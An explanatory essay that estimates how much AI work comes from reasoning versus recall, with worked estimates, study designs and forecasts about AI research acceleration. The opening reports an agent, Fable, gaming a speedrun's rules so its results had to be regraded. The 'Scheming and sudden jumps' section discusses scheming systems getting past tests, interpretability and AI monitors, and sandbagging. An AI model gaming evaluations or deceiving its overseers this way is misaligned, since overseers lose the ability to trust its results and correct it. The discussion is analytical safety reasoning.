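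Agents do better when the goal is to improve a clear number. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable beat the human speed record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. It used a downsampling technique to cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record. Downsampling, which means working with a reduced version of the data, is an old idea, so Fable's technique looks more adapted than invented on METR's scale. Some of Fable's other apparent gains came from gaming the rules, and people had to regrade its work to find the real ones.

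A separate group gave agents the central questions of research papers that weren't yet public. The agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' limits to a lack of creativity and judgement, and leaves open how quickly better training could overcome them. ARC Prize plans to launch a benchmark for the same weakness, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Its tasks will require new ideas instead of applications of known ones.

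### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Epoch AI's test works only until models learn about the method they are supposed to invent. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would stay useful for longer. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported the proposal in October 2026.

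The year 1911 is a good choice because a model could recall the necessary mathematics, which was already in print, but not the fact that it describes gravity. Liu recounts that Einstein had heard lectures on Gauss's theory of curved surfaces as a student, but only realised in 1912 that it might be the key to gravity. A friend, Marcel Grossmann, then led him to Riemann's more general geometry. A model's success would be strong evidence of reasoning, even though much of the finished theory would consist of recalled geometry.

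Running the test properly would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have an introduction from 1960, and one paragraph about curved spacetime would spoil the result. The question would also be hard to word, because asking the model to describe gravity as geometry gives away the main idea, while asking it for something interesting about physics may be too vague to produce a useful answer. Failure would be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1912 than today's leading models train on, so the model might be too weak. No developer appears to have run the test with a model as capable as today's leading ones.

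Liu ran a much smaller test of whether models can recognise the same idea in theorems that look unrelated. Ten models studied eight unlabelled groups of theorems, stated in plain words, and then had to match new theorems to the groups. On one question about a function's values at the edge of a region, GLM-5.3 recognised the theorem but put it in the wrong group, while Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right one. Liu acknowledges that some of the groupings are debatable. The theorems are also standard, and the models have surely seen them, so this tests only one of the abilities behind Einstein's step and can't replace a test with a cut-off year.

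### From solved problems to a share of work

New proofs and unfamiliar games show that AI systems can reach answers they couldn't have stored. R therefore can't be zero for a task set that includes such problems, but these results barely narrow its value further, because discovery takes up only about 0.1% of labour time in the ratings by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga.

Published successes don't give a success rate, even for the domain they come from, because failures are less likely to be published. OpenAI would have had little reason to announce the result if its agents had run for 88 hours and found nothing. When Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, systematically checked how models did on the open problems left by Paul Erdős, their success rate was 1–2%, mostly on the easier ones. Models have become far better since then, but estimating $s_i$ from this autumn's proofs would require the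 same check.

How well a system reasons in one domain is also a poor guide to how well it reasons in another. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, around the time it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Better settings raised its score, but it remained below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Someone who knew only one of these results would have badly misjudged the other.

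ARC Prize argues that its games resemble real work, in which agents meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools and cases that nobody described in advance. This is plausible, but we also need to estimate how often that happens. Suppose 70% of an office's hours go to tasks that are new only in their numbers, 25% to new combinations of known methods, and 5% to unfamiliar environments or new methods. If an AI system succeeds on 60% of the second group and 40% of the third, then R is at most 17% under the low value of $a_i$. Doubling its success on the third group, to which ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical results are most relevant, would add only two percentage points to R.

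Those shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A study could do so by asking workers at random moments what they were doing and whether they, a colleague or a manual already had the answer. It wouldn't need an AI system, and it would probably improve estimates of R more than another set of hard problems would.

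## Combining the measurements into a share

Measuring success and attribution separately for each of O*NET's thousands of tasks would take too long, so a practical estimate has to work with groups of tasks, such as the five levels of cognitive complexity from C0 to C4. For each group, the researcher multiplies three numbers, then adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_g w_g\, s_g\, a_g.$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups, $w_g$ is each group's weight, $s_g$ is its success rate, and $a_g$ is the fraction of its success due to reasoning. M and N are calculated as for single tasks.

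$a_g$ must be an average over successes, not over tasks. Suppose the accounting office's staff now divide their hours equally between routine questions (90% success, a fifth of it by reasoning) and unusual cases (50% success, four fifths by reasoning). Multiplying the average success rate (70%) by the average reasoning share (50%) gives an R of 35%. The correct figure is 29%, which is lower because the system reasons most on the cases it fails most often. If AI systems generally fail more on work that needs reasoning, which seems likely, simple averages will overstate R.

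Anthropic has published a calculation that uses the first two of the three numbers. It estimates "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can do successfully, from how long each task takes, how often workers do it and how often Claude succeeds. Data entry workers have one of the highest scores even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the conversations, because Claude usually succeeds at their main task, entering data from source documents. Microbiologists score lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not hands-on laboratory research, which takes the most time. The calculation doesn't include the third number, so it can't separate reasoning from recall.

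### A worked estimate for digital work

The estimate below is an illustration with assumed inputs. The weights are the shares of US labour time that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga published for fully digital work. The rounded shares for the five levels add up to 48.8%. The illustration assumes a success rate of 65% at every level, roughly what Mertens and colleagues first reported for the best models of the third quarter of 2025 on tasks of three to four hours.

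The table uses two simple rules to decide which successes count as reasoning. Under the first, all success at C2 (contextual judgement) and above counts. Under the second, only success at C3 and C4 counts, and C2 is treated as learned judgement, meaning the system recognises a familiar kind of situation. All figures are percentages of total US labour time.

| Level | Digital work | Completed | R if C2 is reasoning | R if C2 is learned judgement |
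|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 15.3 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 27.9 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0 |
| C3 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 48.8 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 2.7 |

So the AI completes 31.7% of labour time, and R is either 20.8% or 2.7%. N is the other 68.3%, made up of 17.1 points of digital work that the AI fails at and 51.2 points of work that isn't fully digital, which the illustration counts as not completed.

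Reasoning accounts for 66% of the completed work under the first rule and 8% under the second. If the 65% success rate is the same at every level, it cancels out, so these percentages depend only on the weights and the rule.

Neither rule is very plausible as it stands. C2 includes grading students' papers, for example, which probably takes some of both. If $a_2$ is the fraction of success at C2 that comes from reasoning, then

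$$R = 2.7\% + 18.1\% \times a_2,$$

and an even split puts R at 11.7%.

### Changing the base

These are shares of all labour time, including work that takes little thought, which someone asking about intelligence-demanding tasks may want to exclude. If "intelligence-demanding" means all digital and physical work at C2 and above, the base is 49.1% of labour time, and the 20.8% is about 42% of that base. The table compares this with other possible bases.

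| Base | Share of labour time | R if C2 is reasoning | R if C2 is learned judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 100% | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Fully digital work | 48.8% | 43% | 5.5% |
| C2 and above, digital or physical | 49.1% | 42% | 5.4% |
| C2 and above, fully digital only | 32.0% | 65% | 8.3% |

The same calculation therefore supports both the claim that AI does 65% of demanding digital work by reasoning and the claim that it does under 3% of all work that way. The second and third bases are nearly the same size by coincidence. One includes form-filling and leaves out a nurse's judgement at the bedside, while the other does the opposite. This makes a figure of "about 42%" hard to interpret unless its author says which base it uses.

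Using C2 and above as the base also makes the first rule circular. Tasks are in the base because they are rated C2 or higher, and the first rule counts any success on those tasks as reasoning. M is therefore zero by definition, however much the AI remembers. Under the second rule, M is 37% of the same base.

### Which input moves the result most

R is a sum of products, so raising the success rate, the weights or the attribution fractions by a tenth raises R by a tenth. How much uncertainty each input adds to R therefore depends on how far it could plausibly be from its assumed value. The next table shows how R changes from a baseline of 20.8% of all labour time when one input is changed at a time.

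| Input | Change | New R |
|---|---|---|
| Where reasoning starts | C3 | 2.7% |
| Where reasoning starts | C1, so familiar procedures count | 30.7% |
| Success rate | 27%, the MIT study's figure for superior quality | 8.6% |
| Success rate | 78%, its trend extended to the end of 2026 | 25.0% |
| Physical work | Include C2 and above work that needs sensing or moving around but no handling of objects | 27.2% |

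R depends most on where the line between reasoning and recall is drawn. If only the success rate on digital work changed, it would have to fall from 65% to about 8% to lower R to 2.7%, and a rise to 100% would increase R only to 32%.

Disagreements between the models that rated the tasks affect R less than the choice of whether to count C2 as reasoning. If ratings disputed between C1 and C2 make up the same share of digital work as they do of all ratings, they make R uncertain by nearly 6 percentage points. That is a lot for a published statistic, but about a third of the effect of that choice.

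The lower estimate of 2.7% has a different weakness. It depends entirely on digital C3 and C4 work, which makes up only 4.1% of labour time. That share may be too low, because time estimates based on how often people do a task can badly undercount rare, long projects. If the true share were 8.2%, the estimate would double to 5.3%.

The best way to narrow the range would be to test how AI systems succeed on digital C2 tasks. Knowing $a_2$ to within ±0.1 would shrink the uncertainty it adds to R from 18 points to less than 4, a larger reduction than any improvement in the success rate data could achieve.

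### Errors to look for

The illustration applies a single success rate to all levels, which is one of the most common errors. Suppose the system instead succeeds on 80% of C0 and C1 work, 65% of C2, 40% of C3 and 5% of C4. The first estimate of R falls only slightly, from 20.8% to 19.7%, because most of it comes from C2. The second falls from 2.7% to 1.6%.

In Anthropic's records of chat conversations, Claude succeeded on about 70% of requests that took less than a high school education to understand and 66% of those at college level. On requests sent through other companies' software, its success rate fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Claude judged its own success, and people choose what to ask it, so these figures may understate the declines. The 65% also may not hold for fully digital work, because it comes mostly from the written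 parts of tasks that also involve other activities.

The illustration also assumes that the AI did each task the way its rating implies, although an AI system may do a C3 task by remembering a similar case. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga designed their ratings to measure what it would take for AI to halve the time a worker spends on a task, not how the AI does it. Until somebody tests how the AI does these tasks, the 20.8% is only an estimate of how much work rated C2 or above the AI completes.

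Double counting can happen when a model could have reached an answer by either route. In the earlier example of a model that got 90 of 100 questions right, up to 56% of its successes could have been recall and up to 89% reasoning. Using these upper bounds as M and R would give a total of 145%. Reporting three groups is clearer: 10 successes that needed recall, 40 that needed reasoning and 40 that could have come from either.

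No single study supplies all the inputs, but combining figures from different generations of models can give a wrong result. Suppose an older model succeeds on 50% of a group of tasks and 40% of that success comes from reasoning, so R for the group is 20%. A newer model succeeds on 80%, and 70% of that success comes from reasoning, so R is 56%. Multiplying the newer model's success rate by the older model's reasoning share gives 32%, which is wrong for both. Mixing figures from different working conditions can cause the same problem, even when the models are the same age. Anthropic found a 67% success rate in chat, where users can correct Claude as it goes, but only 49% in the single exchanges that make up its data from other companies' software.

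Finally, an estimate can leave out physical work with no note that it does. About 35% of labour time at C2 and above isn't fully digital. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's best-known figure, that 40.2% of labour time is within AI's reach, covers only digital work at C0 to C2 that faces no professional or legal barrier. It would be a poor base for R because it excludes all C3 and C4 work, along with tasks that an AI system might complete but that firms may not be free to give it.

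Some physical tasks also have a part that AI can do. One of the two researchers describes using photographs and Claude to diagnose and fix plumbing problems at home without a plumber. Claude made the diagnosis and a person did the repair. Rating each part separately, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga did with heating repairs, credits the AI for the part that took expertise without counting the whole job as its work.

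### What to report

Two existing reporting standards cover much of what an estimate of R needs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain where test items came from, how representative they are, what counts as correct and how they controlled for contamination. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological risks, has detailed requirements for human comparisons. Adapted to this estimate, and with the errors above in mind, a short checklist would be:

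- The task set, the base for every percentage, and any work left out, such as physical tasks.
- The weights, and how they treat rare, long tasks.
- The AI system's name, version and settings, its tools, and how many attempts it had. These should be the same for success and attribution.
- The standard of success, who judged it, and whether they knew which answers came from AI.
- The definition of reasoning, with R calculated both with and without familiar procedures.
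- The evidence for each $a_g$, and the share of successes open to both routes.
- How many people took the same tests, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use.
- R, M, N and the share due to lookup, each with a range.

The illustration would fail this checklist on attribution because it includes no test of the route. An honest report would give R as a range from 2.7% to 30.7% and explain that most of the range comes from the definition.

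### A direct study

A better study would measure all the inputs on the same tasks with the same AI systems. It could begin by contacting workers at random moments and collecting the task they were doing, along with the files, emails and instructions they were using. A three-week project would then appear in the sample far more often than a ten-minute task, so the researchers could count every sampled task equally without estimating weights separately. They could also collect extra C3 and C4 tasks and reduce the weight of those tasks afterwards. The biggest practical obstacle is probably getting employers to agree to share confidential material.

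Each task would then need several matched variants. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how models should respond to two kinds of change. If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that remembers the original answer will tend to repeat it, while a model that reasons should adapt. A model that reasons should also still succeed when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, but one that relies on memory may fail. The second test is weaker because learned associations can survive rewording, as Nwadike and colleagues point out.

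Private office tasks need a third kind of change. The model can't have stored last Tuesday's supplier dispute, so changing the names and figures will mainly show whether it can apply a procedure to new details. To test for more than that, the researchers should write versions that look routine but contain a detail that makes the usual procedure give the wrong answer. A contract might have the standard payment clause with one unusual exception. Success on versions with new details would support the high value of $a_i$, which counts applying familiar procedures as reasoning, and success on the exceptions would support the low one.

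The wrong answers would also be informative. When Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from well-known riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from answering as if there were still a trick. A model that applies the standard clause despite the exception makes the same kind of mistake, which is good evidence that it followed a familiar pattern.

Rules can keep the variants realistic. Tighidet and colleagues kept dates in their original order and chose new numbers close to the old ones, which prevented implausible results such as a person living to 800. An office study would need similar rules to stop an invoice from falling due before the goods arrive. Tighidet and colleagues also asked some questions that the text couldn't answer. Similar questions would be useful in an office study because noticing that a file is missing is part of most office jobs.

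People from the same occupations should do the original tasks and the variants, but no one should see two versions of the same task. If the AI's success rate falls from 90% to 75% on the variants and the workers' rate falls from 85% to 80%, extra difficulty may explain about 5 points of the AI's fall, and familiarity may explain the other 10. This correction is rough because people also rely on familiar patterns. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and a study of office work should likewise record whether a worker had handled a nearly identical case.

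The judges should be experts who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. An AI judge would be cheaper, and the one Tighidet and colleagues used agreed with people on all 200 short answers to factual questions that they checked. But the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects more than doubled the success rates of two newer models. The judges also need to accept sound answers that the researchers didn't expect. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that some riddles had other logically valid solutions and reported the results both ways.

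Models can give different answers to the same question, so each version needs several attempts. If $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ the number of attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in success rates between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose the average success rate is 65% and the rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 300 tasks and five attempts at each, the margin of error is about 3.9 points either way. Making 50 attempts at each task lowers it only to 3.4, while testing 1,200 tasks with five attempts lowers it to 1.9. Extra money should therefore go mostly to collecting more tasks.

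*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows how to separate such sources of variation and estimate each item's difficulty. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as Executive Gov explains. Estimating R requires the second kind because the sampled tasks are meant to represent work outside the sample. AI systems also tend to get variants of the same task right or wrong together, so the researchers should treat those variants as a cluster when they calculate the margin of error. Tighidet and colleagues did this by resampling whole articles instead of single questions.

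The human part would cost the most. With 300 tasks, four versions of each, three people per version and an average of two hours per attempt, it would take 7,200 hours, or about three and a half working years. A statistics agency or a large research group could manage that. The human results could also be compared with later models, as long as the tasks stay out of training data. The researchers should hold back some tasks and not send them to any AI company until the final test.

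## What a high or low reasoning share would imply for AI progress

Someone who believed R was close to 2.7%, the bottom of the range in the illustration, might expect AI progress to slow soon. If AI systems mostly recall, they should improve only as fast as developers can find more for them to learn. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument.

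### The argument from scarce data

The argument has four premises:

1. Training builds a language model's crystallized intelligence much more than its fluid intelligence, so the model is most skilled where training data is plentiful.
2. Developers have nearly used up the data that people have produced. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI that general-purpose data could run out between 2026 and 2032.
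3. Further gains must then come from synthetic data, which computers generate, or from much more data about particular fields. Developers can't easily get either for every field.
4. Models don't generalise well enough to make up for missing data.

If all four are true, progress will be uneven and will slow where data is scarce. AI should progress faster in programming, mathematics and digital games, because a computer can generate problems and check the answers. Progress should be slower in medicine, because so many processes in the body interact that researchers need many expensive experiments.

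The fourth premise is the most important, and developers' methods give it some support. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how developers clean and paraphrase text to teach a model about one field, or build many simulated environments so that it can practise a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. People generalise to a far wider range of tasks after much less practice. However, a low R wouldn't establish the premise, because a system may recall an answer it could also have worked out.

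The post's author gives only about a 20% chance that a shortage of data will make progress seriously slower than forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will reach various levels of ability. This isn't the chance that models rely mainly on stored patterns, because they could do so without slowing progress much.

The author also warns against extending the trend in METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, to real research. Longer tasks have less training data, and METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project also have doubts about the measure, and point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for an AI company to replace its programmers.

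The post proposes several tests of fluid intelligence. One is a trap game, in which a player's usual habits lead to defeat, such as a version of chess where controlling the centre of the board is a bad idea. Another is whether a model can manage a long task without confusing itself. Claude failed to do this when it played Pokémon and got stuck because of its own bad notes. A third is relearning, in which researchers remove a principle from a model and see whether it can work the principle out again.

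Relearning would be the most direct test of reasoning if researchers could be sure they had removed the principle completely. But Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they can't retrieve, so a model that seems to rediscover a principle may only have found a stored copy. The author of the trap games acknowledges that it isn't obvious what a fair comparison would be, because people are often bad at the games too and need time to adjust.

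### Progress in many fields at once

The author also gives some of the best evidence against the argument. Models have improved in many areas at once, including some where the supply of data has probably hardly changed. For example, the number of chess games in the training text has probably changed little since 2023, yet newer models play much better, especially reasoning models. This may reflect better reasoning, but overall chess strength doesn't show where the improvement came from. A large gain on the positions that Pleiss and colleagues class as far from the training text would be better evidence of reasoning.

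A commenter on the post thinks models are probably mostly crystallized but can also learn general habits for exploring and adjusting to what they find. For example, a model might learn to change one thing at a time and note the result. It would be recalling the habit, but the habit would help it in situations its training data never covered. This weakens the fourth premise without contradicting the first. Such habits may also partly explain why scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose so quickly.

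Another commenter is less impressed by scores on the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles. Gemini 3's written reasoning mentioned the colours of the squares, although its input contained no colours, so the model was evidently familiar with the format. GPT-5.5 also needed 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, while people can solve most of them at a glance. The commenter takes this as a sign of brute force. The colours are good evidence of familiarity, but the long reasoning is, if anything, evidence against recall, because a model that had stored the answers wouldn't need so many tokens to find them.

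### Scheming and sudden jumps

The author considers weak fluid intelligence very good for safety for as long as it lasts. The main worry is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. To avoid being caught, the system might have to get past several layers of oversight, such as tests of its abilities, researchers examining its network, and other AI systems monitoring its work. The author thinks this may take very good general reasoning. Even sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, would be hard to hide unless the system could plan it in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down.

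A low R only weakly supports this argument, because a system that does nearly all of an office's work from memory may still reason well enough to deceive its overseers. Tests of the system's strongest reasoning would be more relevant. The recent proofs of famous open problems show that the best systems are no longer weak reasoners, at least in mathematics.

One commenter thinks that weak fluid intelligence in language models could make AI more dangerous in the long run. If these models learn inefficiently, progress may slow for a while, which would give companies a strong incentive to look for a different kind of AI that learns faster from less data. Once somebody found one, abilities could jump suddenly. The commenter notes that a team at Google DeepMind has endorsed a safety approach that assumes no large jumps. Much safety research also consists of experiments on language models, and its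 results might not apply to the new systems.

The author largely agrees about this danger and predicts that people will eventually find more data-efficient methods. These could benefit from an overhang, meaning data and computing power that companies already have and could immediately use with a better method. The apparent good behaviour of current models would then be little comfort. So a period of weak reasoning helps mainly if people use it for safety work that doesn't depend on how today's models are built, such as securing the computers that AI systems run on.

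### How reasoned answers become stored ones

The split between R and M also changes over time, because AI systems can learn from their own reasoning. *Knowledge reasoning and superintelligence*, a 2025 essay, calls this the knowledge production loop. A system produces new knowledge by thinking a problem through, or by trying something and observing the result. Training stores that knowledge, and the improved system can then produce better knowledge.

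The essay's main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers first used a database of games by human experts to train one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead and find better moves. AlphaGo then played against itself, and the new games became training data for the next version of the networks. A move that one version found only by searching could be the next version's first suggestion.

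Language models go through a similar loop when developers train them on their own reasoning, or train a smaller model on a larger one's. According to the essay, the models of early 2025 could barely do this, because they lacked clear feedback and had too many possibilities to search. It also said they couldn't yet produce knowledge of much value to civilisation, but models have since done so with this year's mathematical proofs. A commenter adds that the loop works far better when a system seeks out informative experiments instead of just trying things.

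Suppose a government changes the tax rules for company vans, and questions about the new rules take up 10% of an accounting office's hours. An AI system reads the rules and gets 80% of the questions right by working through them. The developer then trains the next version on those worked answers. The new version also gets 80% right, but it recalls three quarters of its correct answers.

| Share of the office's hours | First version | Next version |
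|---|---|---|
| R | 8% | 2% |
| M | 0% | 6% |
| R + M | 8% | 8% |

The office would notice no difference except perhaps a lower bill, since recall usually takes less computation than reasoning. R has fallen by three quarters even though the new version may reason as well as the old one. If the developer had instead saved the answers in a file for the system to consult, the six points would have moved to L, the share due to lookup.

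A small R can therefore hide a lot of earlier reasoning. Let $u$ be the share of work that AI systems newly manage by reasoning each year, and $\delta$ the fraction of reasoned work that training turns into recall each year. Then

$$R_{t+1} = (1-\delta)R_t + u, \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \delta R_t,$$

and R settles at $u/\delta$. If $u$ is 2 percentage points and $\delta$ is one half, R stays at 4% while M grows by 2 points a year. After ten years M would be 20 points larger, and all of that growth would have begun as reasoning. These numbers are invented, but they show why one low measurement of R is poor evidence that progress is about to stop. R can be low because systems reason their way to few new tasks, or because developers quickly train them on whatever they work out.

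R can also be high because a system lacks memory. Another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that fluid intelligence is far more important to a system that can never remember its solutions. Such a system has to work everything out again each time, which raises its R without enabling it to do more.

### What a large share of recall could do

The essay describes two hypothetical systems at opposite extremes. One reasons about as well as the language models of 2025 but knows everything civilisation would learn over the next few hundred years. The other is a genius that knows only what people knew in the year 600. The first would probably be far more useful to a hospital or an engineering firm, even though nearly all of its value would come from recall. According to the essay, it is quite plausible that the knowledge production loop could transform the world without AI that reasons much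 better than people.

The LessWrong author also expects big changes in ordinary work even if AI's fluid intelligence stays weak. Technical skill, broad knowledge and moderately general intuition might be enough for AI to outperform existing organisations at many business tasks and smaller coding projects. In finance, for example, a system could read every company filing and news story and use past prices to look for patterns worth trading on.

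Knowing a system's reasoning share, R, would help an employer predict how well the system will cope with change. Suppose two systems each correctly answer 80% of an office's tax questions, one mostly by recall and the other mostly by reasoning from the current rules. They look equally good until the rules change. The first may then keep giving last year's answers until its developer retrains it.

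### A small share that includes AI research

Even a tiny R could have enormous effects if the work it counted included AI research. A system that did all of that research by reasoning would barely raise R, because so few people work in the field. But it could build better systems, which might take over much more of other work. The end point would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached RSI but is giving AI systems a growing share of that work.

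The LessWrong post describes two ways AI progress could go. In the first, AI makes programmers much more productive, but research still depends on expensive experiments and on research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth trying. Research might then become ten times faster over several years of hard work. In the second, AI systems understand the principles of AI research better than the best human experts and overtake them.

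The best evidence on which is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current speedup. It saw no evidence that limits on data, computing power or algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this.

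The finding about data counts against the second and third premises, at least for the work AI companies care about most. The doubling fits either view, because the LessWrong author expected fast progress on well-specified tasks anyway.

Other details fit the first way better. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. If that is even roughly right, and progress has only doubled, this suggests that something else, such as experiments or human judgement, is limiting research. But people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The poor results in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method also fit the first way.

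AI systems also seem to be improving at less clearly defined work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Programming has plenty of data, though, so the rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is a stronger objection to the data argument. The index includes video and 3D design projects, whose results a computer can't easily check. Developers may have collected training data for such work too, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a serious shortage.

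Forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI company in 2027 will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The LessWrong author's 20% was relative to the group's earlier forecasts, which had longer timelines, so it may be out of date.

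One method Lifland and colleagues use extends the recent trend in AI systems' research taste and gives a date of July or September 2027. Research taste could turn out to be largely recall, like a chess master's ability to spot a good move. If AI systems can learn it from records of thousands of past experiments, a system with mostly crystallized intelligence could automate AI research, and a low R would be no reason to expect slow progress.
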